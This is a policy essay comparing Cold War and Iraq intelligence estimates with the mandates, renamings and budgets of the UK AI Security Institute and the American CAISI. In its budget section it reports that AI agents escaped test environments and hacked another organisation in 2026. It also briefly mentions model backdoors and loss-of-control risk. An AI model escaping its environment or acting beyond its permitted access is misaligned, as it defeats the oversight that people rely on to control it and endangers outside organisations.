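American officials first overestimated Soviet missiles, then underestimated them. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later built. The middle of the forecast range was above the true number in only two of 51 comparisons, and the top of the range was high enough in only nine. These figures are hard to reconcile with the belief that military agencies always exaggerate, though critics fairly replied that officials had overstated other things in those years, especially Soviet missile defences.

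The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, shared Wohlstetter's worry. In 1976 it persuaded George Bush, then head of the CIA, to let three outside teams examine the secret data behind the official estimates. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers deliberately picked team members known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, and asked them whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official analysts believed. Nobody asked them to examine the case for less ambitious aims. In twelve weeks the team concluded that the analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, that these leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980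 and 1983.

Team B's report predicted perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235 by then. They eventually built almost 500, according to The Space Review, though production continued into the 1990s. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a submarine detection system that worked without sound, but suggested that they might already have done so. This argument treats missing evidence as a sign of danger, so no observation could count against it. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cold War, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Team B*. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that even the official estimates, which Team B had thought too mild, had exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernize their long-range nuclear forces.

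The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It approved of outside review and thought the teams had made valid technical criticisms, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It did not try to judge which side was right. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, and said that leaks about it were part of a campaign to justify new weapons. Both teams' conclusions were secret, so the public knew mostly what the leakers chose to reveal until declassification after the cold war allowed a proper comparison.

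### September 2001 and the Iraq estimate

Before the attacks of September 2001, American agencies often warned about al-Qaeda but failed to connect what they knew about its plans inside the United States. The CIA had linked two of the future hijackers to al-Qaeda and knew that at least one had travelled to the country, but it didn't put them on a watchlist until late August. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools, and his superiors didn't act on it. The 9/11 Commission (2004) blamed a failure of imagination and poor information sharing.

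A year later, in October 2002, the same agencies stated in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Technical experts at the Energy Department thought that some aluminium tubes, a main piece of evidence for that programme, were for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

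The Bush administration gained the most from the alarming reading. Kaufmann argues that it had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001 and used its control of intelligence to publicize favourable analyses and suppress the others. For example, Brito and Watkins recount how anonymous officials told *The New York Times* about the tubes and Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television, which made a single disputed judgment seem to have independent support. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, points out that governments have a long tradition of overstatement when preparing the public for sacrifice.

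Kaufmann also claims that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, but the official inquiries contradict this. In the United States, a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman (2005) found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed these judgments, though it conceded that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. In Britain, Lord Butler's review (2004) likewise found no deliberate distortion in the secret assessments. It was more critical of the dossier the government published in September 2002, which left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was and so made it look firmer.

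Butler also noticed that analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and then overreacted in their determination not to repeat the mistake. Successive American errors on Soviet weapons, and on the September 2001 attacks and then Iraq, suggest that this may happen quite often. If so, whether an agency overstates or understates threats may depend as much on its last embarrassment as on who funds it.

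Critics had two good objections to the American inquiry. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, which is where Kaufmann saw most of the abuse. It also relied heavily on analysts' own accounts. Paul Pillar, who had been responsible for estimates on the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest pressure. Analysts who know what their government wants may stop questioning evidence that supports it, and then truthfully report that nobody interfered. Pfiffner, in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*, thinks the administration did try to influence the intelligence process but didn't fully succeed.

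Butler's findings have held up somewhat better, although in 2011 Michael Laurie, a retired intelligence general, told a later British inquiry led by John Chilcot that the dossier was meant to make a case for war. In 2016 the inquiry agreed that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, but it found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

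Political pressure probably does more to explain how the two governments presented the threat than why analysts believed in it. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, and they had no reason to help President Bush.

### The dispute over cyber threats

Brito and Watkins thought they saw the same thing happening with computer security in 2011. They mainly criticized *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, and a report by a commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report cited hundreds of thousands of daily probes of Defense Department computers. Brito and Watkins replied that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, so the number of probes is weak evidence of the number of break-ins.

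Clarke and Knake described an attack that could kill thousands of Americans after fifteen minutes' work. They suggested that malicious software had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which official investigators had blamed on overgrown trees, among other causes. They also suggested that hackers had caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which official investigators had blamed on sooty insulators. Clarke and Knake wrote that foreign hackers had planted "logic bombs", programs that can later do damage on command, in the American power grid. Brito and Watkins called this claim speculation. But they accepted Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as proof of a real threat because anyone could examine its code.

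Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins suspected that companies selling security to the government were helping to create demand for it. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's CITP, conceded that contractors were chasing the money but pointed out that researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived. It also argued that attackers could cause the kind of blackout that happens by accident, even if they didn't cause the last one. Too much secrecy makes it hard to justify spending on a threat, but the threat may still be real.

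Later events have mostly supported the reply. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware, which did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of some infrastructure operators for at least five years, preparing for possible sabotage. The agencies described access to the systems rather than planted logic bombs, but their report was close to what Clarke and Knake had alleged.

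None of these attacks caused anything close to the thousands of deaths that Clarke and Knake described, and Brito and Watkins were right that the public evidence in 2011 was poor. Their standard of proof was a good guide to what the public could know, since independent experts examined the Ukrainian attack much as they had Stuxnet. But it didn't show what was likely, and anyone who assumed that unproven threats were improbable would have been surprised by these attacks.

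### Warning too often in good faith

An agency can issue mostly false warnings without exaggerating anything. Suppose that it believes a harm will happen with probability *p*. A false alarm would cost the agency *F* in lost credibility or angry ministers, and missing a real danger would cost it *M*. If it warns, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *pM*. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

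*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a missed threat hurts the agency nine times as much as a false alarm, its threshold for warning is 1/(1 + 9), so it will warn of anything with more than a 10% chance of happening. A minister who wants economic growth might instead punish false alarms that frighten investors and forgive misses. If a false alarm then hurts the agency nine times as much as a miss, the agency will wait until it is 90% sure before warning.

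An AI institute might test 100 models and correctly estimate that 60 have a 5% chance of causing serious harm, 30 have a 20% chance and 10 have a 60% chance. On average, 15 of the 100 would cause serious harm.

| Costs to the institute | Warns above | Warnings | False alarms | Harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much | 10% | 40 | 28 | 3 |
| Equal costs | 50% | 10 | 4 | 9 |
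| A false alarm costs nine times as much | 90% | 0 | 0 | 15 |

In the first row, 70% of the warnings are false even though the institute judged every probability correctly. A critic who counted the false warnings might accuse it of threat inflation, but a fairer check would be whether about a fifth of the models it rated at 20% went on to cause harm. Rating those models at 60% would have been inflation. In the last row, all 15 harms come without warning, though the absence of false alarms might look like restraint.

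The thresholds depend on how much errors harm the institute, which may differ from how much they harm everyone else. If a missed danger does the public nine times as much damage as a false alarm, 10% is the right threshold and the 28 false alarms are justified. The institute leans toward raising alarms if officials receive more blame for a miss than the harm justifies. Public fear can have this effect. A Cato Institute analysis of American counterterrorism after 2001 argues that officials were responding to the public's fear more than creating it.

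The formula assumes that officials estimate the probability honestly and only then decide whether to warn. But Butler's account of analysts overreacting to old mistakes suggests that fear of missing a danger can distort the estimate itself, making the danger seem likelier than the evidence indicates. Publishing the probability with the warning helps because readers can weigh the harms of a false alarm and a missed threat for themselves, and can eventually check whether the probability was right.

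### How far the comparison with AI institutes holds

The secrecy of intelligence work carries over to AI testing, especially now that the US government is moving some tests into classified settings. Like Brito and Watkins, readers of a vague report can't check its claims or safely dismiss them, whether the report is alarming or reassuring.

CAISI now tests Chinese models, so it too compares a rival nation with the United States, but its incentives differ from those of the Air Force during the missile gap. The Air Force benefited when the Soviet Union looked strong. CAISI also promotes American industry, so it might prefer Chinese models to look less capable than American ones and more dangerous to use. It could therefore understate a rival's abilities while overstating the risks of using its models, which would have made little sense for the Air Force.

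Before a model's release, the institute and the developer may be the only ones who can test it, much as the Air Force was for a time the only agency with its list of suspected launch sites. Like Khrushchev, the developer may gain from seeming further ahead than it is. The missile gap lasted four years, but the institute and the developer usually lose their exclusive access when the model goes on sale.

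The comparison between intelligence estimates and AI safety testing starts to fail because AI tests can be repeated. Testers can give a model the same task a hundred times, whereas nobody could rerun 1961 to see whether the Soviets would build more missiles. Outsiders can also repeat the work if they know the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, but they often lack this information. Institutes keep some tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. A developer may also change a model that it runs on its own computers, so outsiders may not be testing the same version.

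Outside checks work best on open-weight models, because any competent laboratory can download them and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't easily check a claim about what a closed model would do without its safeguards.

Universities, companies and nonprofit groups all evaluate AI models today, whereas no university in the 1950s had a spy plane to check the government's estimates. This makes a lasting error about a model's abilities less likely. Still, many of these evaluators depend on the same developers for access, and few can do the most sensitive work on biological weapons. Team B is also a warning that an outside review adds little if its organizers choose the reviewers for their opinions.

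Even a perfectly repeatable test can't settle some of the most important questions. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected a political trick, though the new method was sensible. AI testers face a similar choice between reporting the most that a model can do in expert hands and predicting what people will do with it. Other laboratories can check the first by rerunning the tests, but they have no evidence comparable to satellite photographs for checking the second. An institute could therefore exaggerate or minimize the consequences of a score that everyone agrees is correct.

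## What the renamings changed in the institutes' mandates

Ministers and presidents partly decide which risks an institute tests when they write its mandate. The institutes' new names have been a poor guide to their new duties. Both governments rewrote the duties in 2025, but the American centre's duties stayed almost exactly the same in 2026, when it received its most surprising name.

### Britain, February 2025

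Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after an AI summit in Paris ended. The UK government said in its press release that the institute would concentrate on the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) defended the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He gave Parliament a slightly different account the same day in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

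| Topic | Founding list, 2023 | Texts of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept, with more emphasis |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only implied, as help with doing harm | Added, with a new team |
| Disinformation | Included | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation and damage to democracy | Included | No topic of its own, though Kyle spoke of attacks on democratic institutions |
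| Bias | Included | Dropped |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the press release, present in Kyle's letter and statement |

A topic's absence from these texts is weak evidence that work on it stopped. For example, none of them mentions testing the strength of safeguards, but the institute has continued to do it.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Among other things, the team studies how AI is used to make sexual images of children, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimized for that purpose. This work is some way from the institute's original mission of minimising surprise from advances in AI, because people who make such images don't need a frontier model and the harm is already happening.

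The defence partnership was probably less new than it sounded. The government wrote in the press release that the institute "will also partner" with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. But Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists were already working closely with the laboratory on AI abilities with both civilian and military uses.

The government had ruled out a focus on bias or free speech in its press release. Kyle later told Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" them, which suggested that it never had. He assured Onwurah that the technology department was addressing these matters through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. But developing remedies is different from testing frontier models for discrimination, and the technology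 department no longer exists.

The mention of free speech is odd because it wasn't one of the institute's four original topics. The closest was disinformation, since studying it requires judging what people say. Some American conservatives had come to see AI safety as a cover for censorship, and Kyle may have been answering that accusation more than ending any work. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, later used the word "censorship" when he renamed the American institute in June.

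Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is roughly true of hacking and weapons, but it can't be true of bias, which was also on the founding list. Kyle also told Onwurah that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. That would be a good reason to change the institute's work, which is hard to square with his claim that it wouldn't change.

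The press release alone gave the impression that ministers had also dropped loss of control, but Kyle restored it ten days later. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with such risks.

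Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He probably had Chinese models in mind, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a widely discussed open-weight model a few weeks earlier. He also praised American companies for taking security seriously, but his instruction applies to models from every country.

### The United States, June 2025

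In May 2024, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategic vision for the American institute that covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the institute's founding document, on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with the institute's outside partners, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The word "bias" therefore stayed in the American documents, but it now seemed to mean political slant more than unfair treatment of particular groups.

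Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, because the institute never had the power to limit anyone. He then said the centre would make sure commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

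| Subject | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with developers | Voluntary agreements and guidelines | Kept |
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks |
| Rival countries' models | No separate duty | Look for backdoors and foreign influence; follow their adoption and the state of international competition |
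| Foreign regulation | No duty to oppose it | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules |
| International standards | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | "U.S. dominance" |

The restriction to demonstrable risks is looser than it first appears. Testers can demonstrate a hacking risk by letting a model break into a practice network, but no responsible laboratory would let a model help somebody make a pathogen to see whether it worked, so testers have to infer the biological risk from safer tasks, such as questions about laboratory technique. A reading that excluded all inference would therefore exclude biosecurity, one of Lutnick's own examples. The words "such as" before those examples also leave the list open, so the centre is allowed to test for loss of control. It isn't required to, however, and a director could easily justify avoiding the subject.

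The duties on foreign models were a larger change. The centre now has to assess how widely people are adopting foreign systems and where countries stand in the AI competition, which is closer to market intelligence than to safety testing. Its duty to look for hidden malicious behaviour covers only "adversaries' AI systems", although a disgruntled employee or someone who tampered with the training data could also put a backdoor in an American developer's model. Lutnick said more generally that his department would identify vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so the centre can look for such a backdoor but has no specific duty to do so.

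The sixth and last duty, to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards, has no counterpart in the British texts. Supporting American industry was already part of the mission of NIST, the institute's parent agency, which has long promoted innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement and standards. A measurement agency normally helps industry by being accurate, because manufacturers need reliable measurements. But if the agency must also oppose other countries' rules, its accurate findings may help those countries' case.

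The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No member had reason to object to a name about measurement, although some, including Japan and Canada, still had "safety" in their own institutes' names, while Britain had switched to "security" and the United States to "innovation".

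### "Super Intelligence", autumn 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his social media platform, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc noted that the copy Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives. Four of them run or help run Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which have testing agreements with the centre.

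By the next afternoon, NIST staff had retitled the agency's general page on AI, which was first published nine years earlier and is now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre was therefore probably renamed between those dates, likely because of the order. The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, keeps the sound of the old acronym and moves innovation ahead of standards. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation.

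The duties hardly changed. The current NIST page lists the same six as Lutnick's statement, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". In two places it says "NIST staff" where Lutnick named the Information Technology Laboratory, a division of NIST that works on standards. This could reflect an internal reorganization, and NIST may have made the edit well before the centre changed its name.

The legal meaning hasn't changed either. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. Software that recommends films therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new definition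 for Congress.

The new vocabulary could still make the centre's reports harder to understand. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Testers would now struggle to say clearly in official reports that a model was approaching that level, or that no model was anywhere near it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the term for models close to that level, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

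It isn't clear whether the word makes AI sound safer or more dangerous. The order presents it as a tribute to the technology's "limitless opportunities", but Jason Blazakis pointed out in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that it evokes abundance for optimists and human extinction for many others. Trump seemed to notice the problem in December, when Giella reported him saying "Sometimes it might be too super" and "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

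### Narrowing, continuity or survival

Commentators disagreed about how much the 2025 changes mattered. In a second essay on the American centre, Carvao (2025) called its new name a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, toward putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The mandate no longer mentions public safety or individual rights, which supports this reading. The list of duties supports it less well, because five of the six concern testing, security or both. Only the last is mainly about promoting American industry, though it could influence how staff carry out the other five.

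MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected bipartisan support. Carson also urged lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. Because he was asking this of a Republican Congress, he had good reason to present the centre as the administration's own project. But he was right that model evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers had survived.

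Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had a different worry about the British change, which was that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would give frontier models used in defence "a clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry, but didn't object to the narrower mandate and even welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using these models in defence.

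It is also possible that officials gave up the word "safety" to protect the work. The timing fits, since Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and Kyle announced the British institute's new name three days later. In Washington, the institute's founding order had been revoked, and it needed a supporter in the new administration. Lutnick had announced its new name himself, which gave him a reason to defend the institute. Budget theory would predict this kind of change, in which staff present much the same work in the new government's terms.

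The evidence for this theory is only circumstantial. Ministers announced both names, and no public document shows that staff proposed either. The theory also makes nearly the same prediction as Carson's, that the core work would continue, so it is hard to tell the two apart using the institutes' later reports. Messages from early 2025 about why officials chose the names might make this easier.

Based on the texts alone, the British change looks like a modest narrowing. Ministers removed bias, stopped mentioning disinformation, added crime and kept the subjects that most worried the founders. The American mandate also covers fewer kinds of risk, but it adds duties to the country's industry that a neutral tester wouldn't have.

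### How security and innovation affect findings

A security mandate can push findings toward alarm. Security testers look for the worst thing a capable attacker could do with a model. Their partners in the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services are responsible for finding threats and have little use for a report on something harmless. These partners also fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, so a security mandate leads the institute to warn about less likely threats.

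An innovation mandate makes a false alarm more damaging to an institute. If ministers judge the institute by how quickly businesses adopt AI, a warning that frightens customers away will count against it.

However, a security mandate doesn't always encourage an institute to raise the alarm. Khlaaf's concern applies when the institute's partners want to use the models themselves. A defence ministry that has already planned around a model won't welcome a finding that the model leaks secrets. Security bodies also tend to keep their findings confidential, so an institute with this mandate can warn the government about a model without telling the public.

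The British government combined both aims in its press release, issued the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to promote economic growth. It wrote that a "revitalised" institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". The aim is harmless if the institute earns that confidence by being known for strict tests. But an institute can also boost confidence by finding few problems, at least until a failure occurs. The government didn't say how the institute should respond if an accurate report reduced confidence.

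In the American text, how the two aims apply depends partly on a model's nationality. Suppose CAISI finds that an American model gives useful help with a dangerous biological procedure. Its security duties require it to take the finding seriously, but if it publishes the result, European officials could cite it to support the kind of rule the centre has a duty to resist. Telling the developer privately would satisfy both duties, but the public would not learn of the finding. If the model were Chinese, the centre would not have this reason to withhold the finding.

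## Whether warnings about risk bring the institutes money

Under Niskanen's budget theory, the institutes have a reason to exaggerate danger only if doing so brings them money. So far neither the British nor the American government has clearly raised its institute's budget because of a warning. The British institute's budget has fallen slightly since 2025, and Congress has kept the American institute's at about $10 million a year since 2024, apart from a temporary loan.

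### The British budget

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became UK AISI. The taskforce hadn't yet tested any models, and Sunak didn't meet the three company heads at Downing Street until a month later. Ministers said the money would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, so they were presenting it partly as industrial policy.

The institute's founding paper that November promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. This condition gives staff a reason to keep finding dangers, though they could also meet it by doing useful work.

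DSIT, the science and technology department that then housed the institute, gave it £66 million for 2025/26. In June 2025 the government set departments' budgets for several years ahead, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million. That October, DSIT (2025) divided the sum into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". The annual £60 million is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget, before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 6% less than the £60 million for 2026/27.

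The department's total research budget is due to grow faster than inflation over the same period, and funding for ARIA, an agency that backs high-risk research, will rise from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the department's plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes are due to get less money at the end of the period than in 2025/26. These figures give little sign that the institute's warnings persuaded the department to increase its funding.

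A defender of the budget theory could reply that the institute did well to avoid a larger cut. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects its predecessor had promised, and it could have treated Sunak's institute the same way. The new emphasis on security came four months before the June settlement and may have helped. But if officials adopted it to win money, they secured continued funding but no increase.

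The settlement is also not guaranteed. DSIT called its figures a guide and said it would move money away from work that wasn't delivering the expected outcomes. The government plans another spending review in 2027, so the institute may soon have to argue for its funding again.

Staff numbers have grown much more than the budget. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. It now has more than 100 and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026.

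### The American budget

Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. President Biden then asked for about $48 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute, in fiscal 2025. Congress instead passed a stopgap law that kept most spending near the previous year's level.

For fiscal 2026 Congress again provided up to $10 million for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ notes that Congress also told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI as a whole. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could comply with both instructions while spending very little on CAISI.

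CAISI has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre receives the loan over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* gives a similar figure of just under $15 million and puts the staff at roughly 30. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its funding unless Congress replaces that money.

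| Year | UK AISI (April to March) | CAISI (October to September) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Initial £100m, announced in April 2023 | Up to $10m |
| 2024/25 | Remainder of the initial funding | Stopgap law, at roughly the 2024 level |
| 2025/26 | £66m | Up to $10m, plus about $5m of the loan |
| 2026/27 | £60m | Undecided |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Undecided |

The loan explains most of the disagreement over how much more funding the British institute has than CAISI. Transformer put British funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put it at about eight times. Neither showed its calculation, but an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound reproduces both ratios. The British budget for 2025/26, £66 million, is worth $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan. The current £60 million is worth $80 million, or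 eight times the $10 million appropriation. The current British budget is about five times the American total including the loan.

UK AISI has only about three times as many staff as CAISI, partly because it also pays for outside research. A bigger budget alone wouldn't let CAISI compete for staff, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000. An AI policy expert told Gold that whoever leads CAISI has "to be a missionary to do this job". UK AISI has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer.

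These salaries weaken Niskanen's point about pay, because a researcher at either institute could gain much more by leaving for an AI developer than by exaggerating a report. Researchers still want influence, more colleagues and better equipment, all of which cost money.

### What happened after each alarm

Governments made their funding decisions around four sets of events, and in none of them did an institute clearly raise the first alarm.

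| Event | Who drove it | Funding decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit on AI safety, November 2023 | Ministers, scientists and company heads | Britain promises continued funding; Congress provides up to $10m |
| Changes of emphasis, 2025 | Ministers in both countries | Britain goes from £66m to £60m a year; Congress stays at up to $10m |
| Alarm over Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Members of Congress propose $15m, $20m and $100m |
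| AI agents leave test environments, summer 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic and Meta | No American increase enacted by early December |

The Mythos episode is the best evidence that fear of AI is linked to funding for the institutes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, 50% more than its current appropriation.

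The increase is smaller than it seems, because it would only match what CAISI already has with the loan, and some of it would go to a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee's passage on CAISI is about voluntary standards and testing, which legislators had supported before April, and doesn't mention Mythos. The alarm may well have helped, but the chip grants suggest the committee also had other aims.

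In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents soon afterwards. These incidents should lead to more funding if frightening events reliably do, but it is too early to see any effect in the American budget. Congress is still working on the budget for fiscal 2027, the first that could reflect either the escapes or Mythos.

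There is no sign of a large British increase either. The Associated Press comparison from November still fits a budget of £60 million.

### Attempts to raise the American budget

Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. It first authorizes a programme, often with a maximum sum, and then appropriates the money, which may be less. The bills that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis concern the first step, so even one that authorized a large sum wouldn't itself provide any money.

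Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, made the most ambitious proposal. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, would authorize $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer. But the draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found this part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

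Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both.

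Accounts differ on why the higher figure failed. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. They said the rule blocked the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. At the meeting Roll Call described, the science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but didn't want to endanger the bill, and Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

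In Niskanen's theory, a sponsor that doesn't know what the work costs tends to overpay. Here legislators didn't know the cost, but they postponed the increase.

None of these proposals has yet given CAISI more money. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. Congress also hasn't settled the appropriation for fiscal 2027. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its November bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. Negotiations are still under way, and the current stopgap law expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

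### Who asked for the money

The most prominent request came from OpenAI, a company that CAISI tests. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged legislators to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and to add specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked them to reject any requirement that companies get federal approval before releasing a model.

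OpenAI makes the same case in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*. It wants CAISI to become the main federal authority on frontier AI safety, with permanent funding and more freedom in hiring, and to receive these resources before taking on any significant new responsibilities.

OpenAI's support for CAISI doesn't show that the company wants a weak tester, because a centre with more specialists would find more faults in OpenAI's models. But a well-funded voluntary tester helps it argue that licensing is unnecessary. If CAISI's staff came to see OpenAI as their best advocate in Congress, their wish for a larger budget would give them a reason to judge its models leniently and offer reassurance rather than warnings. No published evidence shows that this has happened, and OpenAI's support has so far brought the centre no money.

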